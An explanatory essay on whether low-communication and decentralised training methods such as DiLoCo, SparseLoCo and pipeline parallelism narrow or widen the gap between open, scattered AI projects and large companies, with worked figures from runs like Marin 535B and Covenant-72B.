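# Will the next machine-learning methods spread AI development or concentrate it?

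## The question, and how models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and building one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Companies have mostly done this arithmetic in large data centres, on thousands of chips controlled by one organisation. Researchers are also trying to build models across several data centres, on machines that belong to many different people, and in projects that publish their work as they go. Some new methods make these approaches cheaper. Others help only on large machines with closely connected chips, which makes it harder for outside groups to keep up. The question is whether the methods now arriving will lower or raise the cost of building capable models in scattered, open groups, compared with the cost inside one company.

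### What training consists of

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a huge body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher its loss. The training program then computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with the next batch of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and says researchers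 can use it to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model on tasks. The model makes an attempt, an automatic checker or another model scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Kaplan lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills for this stage. The model produces its attempts by inference, which means running with its weights fixed, as a chatbot does when it answers a question. Inference needs no gradients, and copies of a model can do it in parallel without exchanging anything.

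Nearly all of this runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many multiplications at once. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. The usual estimate for pretraining is 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The six counts the operations per weight for each token: one multiplication and one addition to process the token, plus about four more to compute the gradients.

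Marin 535B, an openly built model that finished pretraining in November 2026, shows the scale of these quantities. It has 535 billion weights, but it is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model chooses 8 of 384 experts for each token, in addition to 2 that always run. About 23 billion weights are therefore active at a time, and only these count towards N. With 18 trillion tokens, the formula gives roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that used all 535 billion weights on every token would have needed about 23 times as much.

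The hardware has to supply memory as well as arithmetic. During training, it must store each weight along with its gradient and some running statistics, which Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, puts at 16 bytes per weight in total. For Marin, that comes to almost 8 tebibytes. One Nvidia B200 chip holds 185 gibibytes, so more than forty chips have to share one copy of the model and constantly pass data to each other.

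How fast they can do so depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. In Marin's cluster each chip can send up to 900 gigabytes per second to others in the same rack, and 50 gigabytes per second to chips in other racks. A decent home connection carries 100 megabits, or 0.0125 gigabytes, per second. One full set of gradients for this model, at two bytes each, is about a terabyte. It would take a little over a second to cross a link inside the rack, about 21 seconds between racks, and about a day over the home connection. Marin's run took some 390,000 steps at around 18 seconds each. Sending a full set of gradients over a home connection at every step would have stretched eighty days of training to roughly a thousand years. Nobody proposes this, but it shows roughly how much communication a method for scattered machines has to save.

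### Where the machines are, who owns them, and what outsiders get

People often use "decentralised", "distributed" and "open" almost interchangeably, and the confusion weakens the argument. A training run can be distributed (spread out) without being decentralised (shared), and it can be open without being either.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates location from ownership in a chart that plots the number of contributing parties against the number of sites. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 alone at one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, all under its own direction. INTELLECT-1, a project of the startup Prime Intellect, had many contributors on several continents. The chart has only a question mark for the remaining case, in which many parties pool chips in one building.

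Distributed training, in the broad sense, means training one model on machines in several places, whoever owns them. Decentralised training is the narrower case in which many independent owners contribute machines and none controls them all. Kryś and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, keeping "distributed" for runs with a central coordinator. The same techniques serve both. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, a method for linking distant data centres, rests on ideas closely related to those behind Covenant-72B, which independent participants trained over the internet. In practice, decentralisation is a matter of degree. Most networks keep either a central server that merges the updates or an organisation that tells each machine what to do, and as of mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol without at least one of them.

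Openness concerns the finished model, and it also comes in degrees. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code needed to replicate or modify the work. Open source is much rarer. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Open development goes further by letting outsiders watch and contribute while the model is still being built.

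None of this depends on where the chips are. A company can train a model on its own cluster and give the weights away, as DeepSeek does, and volunteers who train one together could technically keep its weights private.

### Marin 535B: open work on concentrated machines

Marin is completely open, but it is also about as concentrated as a project of its size could be. David Hall and Percy Liang began it at Stanford in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the project releases its weights, intermediate checkpoints, data recipe, and the code for everything from data processing to inference. The project also published the loss curve live, including failures.

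The run used 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at the cloud company CoreWeave, and one team of about ten people managed it. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang paid for the chips. Open Athena said in its announcement that computing on this scale is out of reach for most academic labs and non-profits, and even for most commercial labs. This run depended on a donation, so other groups can't get the same computing by copying its methods.

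The model's design also relied on this concentration. The team first planned 360 billion weights, the most it could fit in a single rack with its original approach, in which chips fetch the weights they need from one another. It then switched to expert parallelism, in which each expert stays on its own chip and the tokens' activations (the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next) travel to it and back. Wojdyla reports that this allowed a model about 50% larger with the same 23 billion active weights. The extra capacity required almost no additional arithmetic, but the method creates heavy traffic between chips. A rack can handle that traffic at 900 gigabytes per second, but an internet connection is too slow. The technique therefore makes a good model cheaper for anyone with the right cluster but does little for others.

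Pretraining had a planned end date of 1 December 2026. It actually finished on 5 November, according to Dial, nearly four weeks ahead.

Before the run, the team also published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from many kinds of source. The forecast was extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller. In early September, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run was going "almost boringly well" and matching the predictions, and two earlier Marin models of this type had landed within 1 percent of their loss targets. The forecast probably held, but this evidence is indirect and only the final Paloma score would confirm it. Even a score clearly better than the forecast would be a little hard to interpret. Open Athena had called the forecast a lower bound because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run, and the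 team did change the mix of data partway through.

This kind of predictability is worth money, especially to a small group. A company can absorb a failed run, but Marin had one large allocation of chips and a December deadline. Dial describes rejecting designs that differed greatly from the earlier models, unless their advantages were large enough to make up for losing the evidence that the earlier designs were stable.

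Marin also depends on a handful of labs for data. Its collection began with 152 open datasets, and anyone can inspect the list and the processing code, but *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) points out that most of the volume comes from those labs. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) finds very little high-quality public data for reinforcement learning, and places Marin's previous model, Snowball, nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size.

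### When scattered work is cheaper

Suppose a group could either rent chips in one data centre or use the same kind of chip in many places. The scattered chips will get less done per hour. Call the share they manage η, the training efficiency: useful training per chip-hour in the distributed run, divided by what the same chips would achieve in one data centre. Distributed work is then cheaper only if

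price per scattered chip-hour ÷ η < price per data-centre chip-hour.

*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a hobby project in which one person rented eight B200s for 43 hours for $998, or about $2.90 per chip-hour. At that price, scattered chips are worth using only if they cost less than $2.61 an hour when η is 0.9, $1.74 when it is 0.6, or 87 cents when it is 0.3. Marin's run took about 1.5 million chip-hours, which would cost a little over $4 million at the hobbyist's rate, before salaries and trial runs. With an η of 0.6, the same training would need about 2.5 million chip-hours.

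η accounts for two losses. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, and if the machines synchronise less often to avoid the waiting, the copies of the model diverge and each FLOP improves the model less. Keeping the chips busy is therefore weak evidence of a high η on its own. A run that keeps its chips 80 percent as busy as a data centre would, with each FLOP 90 percent as useful, has an η of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

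It's also easy to confuse η with utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a run achieves. Marin reached 21.5 percent of peak inside a first-rate cluster. This run is the baseline, so its η is 1 by definition. A scattered run on the same chips at half that utilisation, with equal learning per FLOP, would have an η of 0.5.

The rule depends on accurate prices. The price of scattered computing has to include electricity, coordination and the cost of checking other people's work. Someone still pays for the electricity, even though a volunteer's chip may be free to the project.

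Sometimes there is no data-centre price to compare with, because nobody will sell that much capacity in one place. This happens both to small groups that can't lease hundreds of chips and to companies doing the largest training runs. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A company that can't find enough power at one site may well accept an η below 1 and train across several.

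### Why cheaper need not mean closer

Say an open group can spend $5 million on a model and a leading company $500 million. A new method arrives that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result, a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The group can now build what used to cost $50 million, which for the group is a very big change. But the company can use the method too, and its $500 million now does the work of $5 billion. The ratio between them was 1 to 100, and it still is. In general the group's effective budget relative to the company's is

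(group's gain × group's budget) ÷ (company's gain × company's budget),

and when the two gains are equal they cancel.

Developers do seem to spend their savings this way. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, for roughly half a million dollars. It then scaled its recipe up tenfold, to about $4 million, and got a better model. Magic says such efficiency "means stronger models at all budgets".

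For distributed methods, Kryś and colleagues expect the largest data-centre operators to stay ahead, since they can typically adopt any useful innovation quickly and will still own far more chips. That seems right for a method that improves training everywhere, but less obviously so for one that only helps with slow links. A company with everything in one building already has an η of 1 and gains nothing from such a method, whereas a scattered group that goes from 0.4 to 0.9 gets 2.25 times as much out of the same machines, which would narrow the gap. Whether the gap narrows in practice depends on how many leading companies already need more than one building and would therefore gain too. The power figures suggest that some do.

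Whether the absolute cost or the ratio matters more depends on what one wants from open groups. A university lab that needs a model good enough for a particular line of research benefits whenever the absolute cost falls. The ratio matters to anyone who hopes that such groups will rival the leading companies. The properties that affect both are, in order, how much the machines must communicate, how large each machine must be, whether reinforcement learning can run across scattered sites, whether separately trained parts can be combined into one model, whether a project can check strangers' work and gather enough machines, whether the gains from better algorithms grow with the budget, and whether other developers can copy an advance.

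## Synchronising copies of a model over slow links

The standard way to train one model on several machines is data parallelism. Each machine starts with a copy of the same weights and computes gradients on a different part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. They have to exchange full gradients at every step.

Home connections are far too slow for this with a model of Marin's size, and can handle only much smaller models. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, starts from a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. In ten minutes that link carries 36 billion bits. If half of the time goes on sending and half on receiving, and each gradient takes 32 bits, the largest model that fits has about 560 million weights, which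 Epoch rounds to 600 million. That is about a thousandth of the size of Marin 535B, even with a long wait of ten minutes between steps.

A group with slow links can exchange updates less often or make each update smaller, and the largest training runs over the internet do both.

### Exchanging less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets the replicas drift apart for a while and then pulls them back together. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how it behaves as models grow. One round goes like this:

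1. All M replicas start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains by itself for H steps on its own data and ends with slightly different weights, θₘ.
3. Each replica computes how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ. The replicas exchange these differences and take their average, Δ.
4. An outer update treats Δ as if it were a gradient. It adds Δ to a fading record of earlier movement, v ← βv + Δ, and then changes the shared weights, θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv). Every replica copies the new θ and the next round begins.

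Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two replicas train it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. With α = 1 and no record of earlier movement, the new shared value is 0.92, the average of the two copies. The record v, called momentum, pushes the weight further in the direction it has moved over past rounds. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) removed the momentum when training a model with 512 million weights, and the final loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87.

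The replicas communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion weights. To spend half of their time computing, the replicas needed a link of 126.5 gigabits per second if they synchronised at every step, and 2 gigabits per second if they synchronised every hundred steps.

The replicas learn different things between exchanges, and averaging them usually produces a slightly worse model than training a single model on all the data. Longer gaps between exchanges make the result worse, although Charles and colleagues found that they affect large models less than small ones. According to Epoch, the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

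A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times while the chips continue training. The total amount of data exchanged stays the same, but the peak bandwidth needed falls and the machines spend less time waiting.

INTELLECT-1 was the first well-known test of DiLoCo on a larger model over the internet. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens. Its copies synchronised every 100 steps, sending 8 bits per weight instead of 32. At its peak the run had about 14 peers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round of the INTELLECT-1 run took about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of synchronising, so the chips were computing about 82 percent of the time.

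### Sending smaller updates

SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, keeps DiLoCo's rounds but sends only a small part of each difference. Every replica has a private store, e, with one number per weight. After its H local steps, it does the following:

e ← βe + Δₘ

sₘ = Q(Top-k(e))

e ← e − sₘ

The replica first adds its latest movement to what it did not send in earlier rounds. It picks the k largest entries, ignoring their sign, and rounds them with Q to form its update, sₘ. It then subtracts sₘ from the total and stores the remainder for the next round. After the replicas exchange updates, each one averages them and makes the same change, θ ← θ − α × (average of all sₘ).

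Covenant-72B, the largest run to use this method, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest entries in each, or 1.6 percent. It rounds each entry to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and uses another 12 bits to record the entry's position in the block, since 2¹² is 4,096. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, six-sevenths of which record positions. The full block would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per weight, or 146 times as much, which is the compression ratio Lidin and colleagues report. That ratio somewhat overstates the improvement, since INTELLECT-1 had already gone down to 8 bits per weight. Compared with that, each update is about 37 times smaller.

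The store makes it workable to leave out 98 percent of every update, because small changes that keep pointing the same way add up there until they are large enough to send. For example, a weight might move by 0.01 in every round, which is too little to reach the top 64. With β at 0.95, its entry in the store grows to 0.0195 after two rounds and would eventually approach 0.2, twenty times the movement of a single round.

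Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model of 512 million weights, with eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. The last column is the size of an update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Final loss | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total sent per replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB |
| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
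| SparseLoCo, largest 3.12% | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, largest 0.78% | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

Surprisingly, SparseLoCo can beat DiLoCo while sending a thirtieth of the data. Sarfi and colleagues think the store acts as momentum, because it also accumulates movement over many rounds. This would explain why adding Top-k to DiLoCo without removing its momentum gave poor results. It would also explain why sending more data eventually stops helping, since a replica that sends everything empties its store each round and has nothing left to act as momentum. The choice of entries also matters. Sending a random 3.12 percent of them gave a loss of 2.98.

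### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developer, Covenant AI, let anyone with a suitable machine join the training, and at least 70 peers contributed at some point. Each round used updates from at most 20 peers, and from 16.9 on average. As of July 2026, Sarfi and colleagues described it as the largest run of this kind. By the usual formula of 6 × weights × tokens, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a fifth as much as Marin 535B.

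Each round consisted of 30 local steps in a fixed 20-minute window, followed by an exchange through Cloudflare's online storage. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Peers came and went during the run. At one point fewer were contributing than the schedule assumed, so the team held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps to extend the run.

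Lidin and colleagues compare the model with K2, from the open project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, both of which were trained in ordinary data centres. The scores show the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before any fine-tuning.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOP (6 × N × D) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
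| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

These are respectable results for a model trained over the internet, and the MMLU score is far better than INTELLECT-1's 32.7. But they are weak evidence about training efficiency, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and developers have since learned a lot about choosing data. Lidin and colleagues attribute the lower scores on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande mainly to differences in data and training recipes. They may well be right, but the same differences could explain the higher scores on MMLU and ARC.

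Sarfi and colleagues report that Covenant-72B scored only 61.1 on MMLU after a trillion tokens, below both of its rivals. The run ended with a short phase on 14 billion tokens of instructions, code, mathematics and other selected text, which probably accounts for most of the later rise in its score. A proper estimate of η would need a second model of the same design, trained on the same data in one data centre. Sarfi and colleagues consider this too expensive to be practical at this size.

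### The 70 seconds

The reported exchange time does not fit the reported connection speeds. Lidin and colleagues say that no node exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. One update contains 14 bits for each of 1.6 percent of the model's 72 billion weights, or about 16 gigabits in total. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes about 143 seconds, twice the reported total exchange time. Each peer then downloads updates from up to 19 others. Nineteen updates total about 300 gigabits, which takes about ten minutes to download at 500 megabits per second.

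Better encoding of the addresses can't account for the difference. Lidin and colleagues calculate that even a perfect encoding would need 7.4 bits per address, and the upload alone would still take more than a minute and a half.

The discrepancy remains unexplained. It would nearly disappear if the limits applied to each chip rather than each peer, because eight chips would then share 4 gigabits per second and the downloads would take about 75 seconds, close to the reported 70. But both papers state the limits per node, and Sarfi and colleagues describe the 70 seconds as a test measurement on a 70-billion-weight model with 20 peers, during which "the test node" stayed below those speeds. They also report 12 seconds for an exchange with an 8-billion-weight model, which should take about a minute if the compression was the same.

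The two readings imply different kinds of participants. If the 70-second figure is right, each peer needs a connection of more than 4 gigabits per second, which is normal in a data centre and rare at home. If the speeds are right, an exchange takes about 12 minutes and the chips compute 62 percent of the time instead of 94.5 percent. The run worked either way, but it is doubtful that its chips computed 94.5 percent of the time over ordinary internet links.

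### What each extra replica costs

η also depends on how much the model learns per FLOP, and this falls as the number of replicas grows.

Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 2.4 billion weights with one, two, four and eight replicas, keeping the total amount of data the same for each model size. With eight replicas, the final loss was 3.9 percent higher than with data parallelism for the smallest model (35 million weights) and 1.1 percent higher for the largest. Making up for a 1 percent higher loss takes about 23 percent more computation, because loss falls very slowly as training grows. In their fit, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of weights, and they increase the data in step with N, so FLOP grows with N².

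Epoch AI reads these results as a factor of 1.5 in computation at eight nodes, and extrapolates to a factor of 6 at 10,000. The second number follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the cost by 1.5. Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula with the number of replicas in it:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Solving this for the computation needed to reach a fixed loss gives a factor of 1.6 at eight replicas and nearly 9 at 10,000.

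Neither extrapolation deserves much trust. Charles and colleagues never went beyond eight replicas, and the two obvious corrections point in opposite directions. Larger models lose less, so the true cost at the frontier could be lower than the formula implies. Even this trend may be running out, however. With four replicas, the loss was 0.26 percent higher than data parallelism at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. (For the two larger models, Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller runs instead of searching for them, which may have hurt a little.)

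However, loss seems to rise faster with added replicas in the experiments that used more of them. Sarfi and colleagues trained their 512-million-weight model with 8, 16 and 32 replicas, synchronising every 50 steps. DiLoCo's loss was 4.5, 6.7 and 8.9 percent higher than with data parallelism. The gap grew by about two percentage points per doubling, whereas the formula predicts less than one. SparseLoCo at its best did better, at 3.3, 4.1 and 7.1 percent, but its gap also widened with more replicas.

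Covenant-72B synchronised every 30 steps and sent a smaller share of its entries than the best settings in these tests. The closest test used 16 replicas and sent 1.56 percent of entries. Its loss was 2.6 percent higher than with data parallelism when the replicas synchronised every 15 steps, and 8.6 percent higher when they synchronised every 50. The penalty is probably a good deal smaller for a model 140 times larger, but nobody has measured it.

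Another, simpler obstacle to 10,000 replicas is that they would get through the training data in too few rounds. Each Covenant peer processed about 390,000 tokens per step, or 12 million per round. At that rate, 10,000 peers would process the entire 1.1 trillion tokens in about nine rounds, which leaves very few chances to merge what they have learned. Adding this many peers only makes sense if the training run is much larger or each peer does much less work per round.

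Each peer's traffic also grows with the number of peers, because in Covenant's scheme every peer downloads every other peer's update. An older technique, ring all-reduce, passes partial sums from machine to machine, and each machine handles about two full updates' worth of data, however many take part. At 8 bits per weight, ring all-reduce would move less data per peer than Covenant's scheme once there are more than about 70 peers.

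In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this growth by dropping the requirement that all replicas agree. They use a gossip method, in which each replica exchanges data with only a few others per round and its partners change from round to round. Because the replicas no longer share a starting point, an update such as "this weight fell by 0.1" would be ambiguous. SPICE instead sends the new values of selected weights, corrected for earlier changes that the sender held back. With 16 replicas, each one must send 1.875 numbers per weight under ring all-reduce but can send just 0.125 under SPICE. SPICE also reached a lower loss than the other gossip methods in the comparison, but this is early evidence because the test used only 32 replicas of a model with only 134 million weights.

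### What large companies gain

Google's researchers developed DiLoCo with linked data centres in mind, and the company has taken it furthest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the average benchmark score was 64.1 percent, against 64.4 for conventional training. Google could also mix two generations of its chips in one run, which lets it use older or idle hardware wherever it is.

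In the new version, each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously without waiting for the others and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. When a fragment of the model is due for merging, the syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, though it may wait a little longer for slower ones if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data and sends the merged fragment back while training continues. A learner that breaks down misses some merges and later picks up the current model weights.

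This mainly helps with hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and in a conventional run one failure can stop everything. In a simulation Douillard presents, conventional training does useful work 27 percent of the time and Decoupled DiLoCo 88 percent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper from the same Google team, shows that the 27 percent is for a system that can't continue without its failed chips, while one that can drop them reaches 58 percent. At 150,000 chips, a system that can drop failed chips already reaches 88 percent, and splitting the run among eight learners raises that to 98. The benefit therefore grows with the size of the cluster, and a project with a few hundred chips gets almost none.

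Data transfer also limits large clusters within a single building. Beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens stop improving the update. If a company adds chips without enlarging the batch, each chip has less to compute per step, but the gradients are as large as before. Suppose a step takes 20 seconds of computing and one second of communication. With ten times the chips, the computing takes 2 seconds, and if communication still takes one, a third of the time is spent waiting. DiLoCo helps by reducing the number of exchanges and, in experiments by Charles and colleagues, by tolerating larger batches. Even with a single replica, which needs no synchronising, its outer update gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at every model size they tested.

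A company with very good links may not need DiLoCo. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on about 3,000 chips in two data centres some 1,000 kilometres apart. It kept more than 96 percent of the speed it had measured in a single data centre by running the communication between the sites alongside other work. Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie, quoted on the web page *multicluster training*, describes a network between the company's AI data centres with a capacity of up to 400 terabits per second. That capacity, which is for the whole network rather than one connection, is 800,000 times the download speed reported for a Covenant peer.

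Epoch describes how a company short of power could split a 10-gigawatt training run among ten sites of one gigawatt each, and notes that Microsoft and Google are already building connected data centres on the gigawatt scale.

### Whom cheaper synchronisation favours

These methods let scattered groups train a model together, which data parallelism can't do over home connections because its η there is practically zero. If Covenant's chips really computed for 94.5 percent of the time, and the learning penalty was around Epoch's factor of 1.5, its η was about 0.63. At the hobbyist's price of $2.90 for a chip-hour in a data centre, scattered chips would then be worth using below $1.83 an hour. The true figures may be lower, because the project's scoring system accepted updates from an average of 16.9 of the 24.4 active peers, so about 30 percent of the submitted updates went unused. If all the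 rejected peers had done honest work, η would fall to 0.44 and the break-even price to $1.27.

A large company gains less in percentage terms, but spreading out also harms its training much less. The harm depends on the number of replicas, and a company with two or four enormous sites needs only two or four. At 10 billion weights, Charles and colleagues found that two replicas did slightly better than data parallelism, and the 0.29 percent penalty for four corresponds to about 6 percent more computation. A network of small contributors needs far more replicas to reach the same total computing power, and it loses more with each doubling. The method therefore favours an owner of a few large sites over a crowd of small ones.

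Whether this widens the gap depends on what limits each side. Companies that have run out of power at their largest site could use more computation by joining several sites over slow links, and the ratio of their computation to everyone else's could grow. For the scattered groups, bandwidth seems to be becoming less of a constraint. Epoch estimates that smaller updates, like SparseLoCo's, could have allowed an INTELLECT-1-style run to use about 64 times as much computation, and that communicating while computing could add another factor of four. Together that comes to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the size of Marin's run. Covenant reached less than a thirtieth of that estimated total, with about 17 peers contributing at a time. Each peer had to hold and train a complete copy of the model, and few people own a machine that can do so.

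## How large a machine each participant needs

Anyone could join the training of Covenant-72B, but each participant needed a server with eight B200 chips. At 16 bytes per weight, training a model with 72 billion weights takes 1.15 terabytes of memory. Eight B200s hold about 1.5 terabytes, which leaves some room for activations. A good gaming card holds 24 gigabytes, so it would take at least 48 of them to hold the same 1.15 terabytes.

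Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rent for such a server at about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month, and concludes that almost nobody can take part. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, a startup with a competing method, and the price looks high. The hobbyist Vergnes paid about $23 an hour for the same eight chips, though even that comes to about $17,000 a month.

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo let owners of large servers train a model faster together, but each owner still needs a machine that could train the model alone, given enough time.

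### Splitting a model by layers

The alternative is pipeline parallelism. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the activations from the layer before. In a pipeline, every peer holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. One training step goes like this:

1. The first peer runs some text through its layers and sends the resulting activations to the second peer, which does the same, and so on.
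2. The last peer computes the loss and the gradients for its own weights. It also computes how the loss would change if each activation it received had been slightly different, and sends these activation gradients back.
3. Each earlier peer uses what comes back to compute the gradients for its own weights, and passes activation gradients further down the line.
4. Every peer updates its own layers.

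A group could in principle split one copy of a model as large as Covenant-72B across 48 gaming graphics cards connected in a row, though no member could train any part of it alone.

If a batch of text went through the pipeline whole, only one peer would work at a time. Developers cut the batch into M microbatches so that the first peer can start on the second microbatch while the second peer works on the first. With P stages, M microbatches take M + P − 1 turns, and each peer is idle for (P − 1) ÷ (M + P − 1) of the time. For 16 stages, that is 48 percent with 16 microbatches and 19 percent with 64. In *Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism*, the startup Pluralis Research avoids the idle time by letting stages update their weights without waiting for each other. The weights have then already changed by the time their gradients arrive, so Pluralis adapts the momentum in the update to compensate.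 It has tested this on models of up to a billion weights.

Traffic is the harder problem. A Covenant peer could train for 20 minutes before exchanging anything, but a peer in a pipeline can't begin until the activations arrive, so data has to cross every link in both directions at every step. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion weights and 32 layers. For one text of about 4,000 tokens, the activations between two layers come to 67 megabytes, which take more than 5 seconds to cross a link of 100 megabits per second. With one layer per peer, it takes about three minutes to pass the text through the model once, before any gradients come back. On a fast data-centre network, the same transfers take 0.18 seconds in total.

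### Why wider models cope better with slow links

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues pointed out in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) that communication becomes less of a bottleneck as models grow. A model's width is the number of activations it passes from layer to layer for each token. Doubling the width doubles this traffic but quadruples the number of weights in each layer, and therefore the arithmetic, so each chip spends twice as long computing for every byte it sends. The researchers call this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, while the result contains n² numbers to send.

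Researchers measured how much of the time a chip was busy over links of 500 megabits per second. The network delay between two continents is roughly 100 milliseconds.

| Model | Width | Busy, no added delay | Busy, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, a small early language model | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| Larger BERT-style model | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| Model with layers the size of GPT-3's | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |
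| Width 4,096, three layers per peer, 8-bit activations | 4,096 | 90% | 72% |

Faster chips reduce this advantage because they finish computing sooner but wait just as long for data. In another test by Ryabinin and colleagues, with ordinary layers, T4 chips (small, cheap data-centre cards) reached 46 percent of the speed they would have had with an infinitely fast network, while the much faster A100s reached 32 percent of theirs.

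SWARM runs a pipeline on unreliable machines. Several peers serve each stage, and a routing program sends each microbatch to one of them, favouring the faster ones. If a peer disappears, its neighbours take over. Every five minutes, peers can move from the least busy stage to the busiest. Ryabinin and colleagues ran a simulation using a record of real dropouts and found that throughput was 96 percent of the ideal with these moves and 83 percent without them.

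They also trained a model for about four weeks on 400 rented T4 GPUs that the cloud provider could reclaim at any moment. It learned about as well as the same model on 128 A100s with data parallelism. However, the 16 layers in each stage shared one set of weights, so the model had only about a billion distinct weights and peers had fewer gradients to exchange.

### Compressing activations

Sending activations in 8 bits instead of 32 makes them four times smaller, but a home connection requires a reduction closer to a hundredfold. SparseLoCo's method of sending only the largest entries doesn't work well for activations. A replica can send the rest of its update in a later round, but a layer needs its whole input immediately, and any error in that input passes through all the layers that follow.

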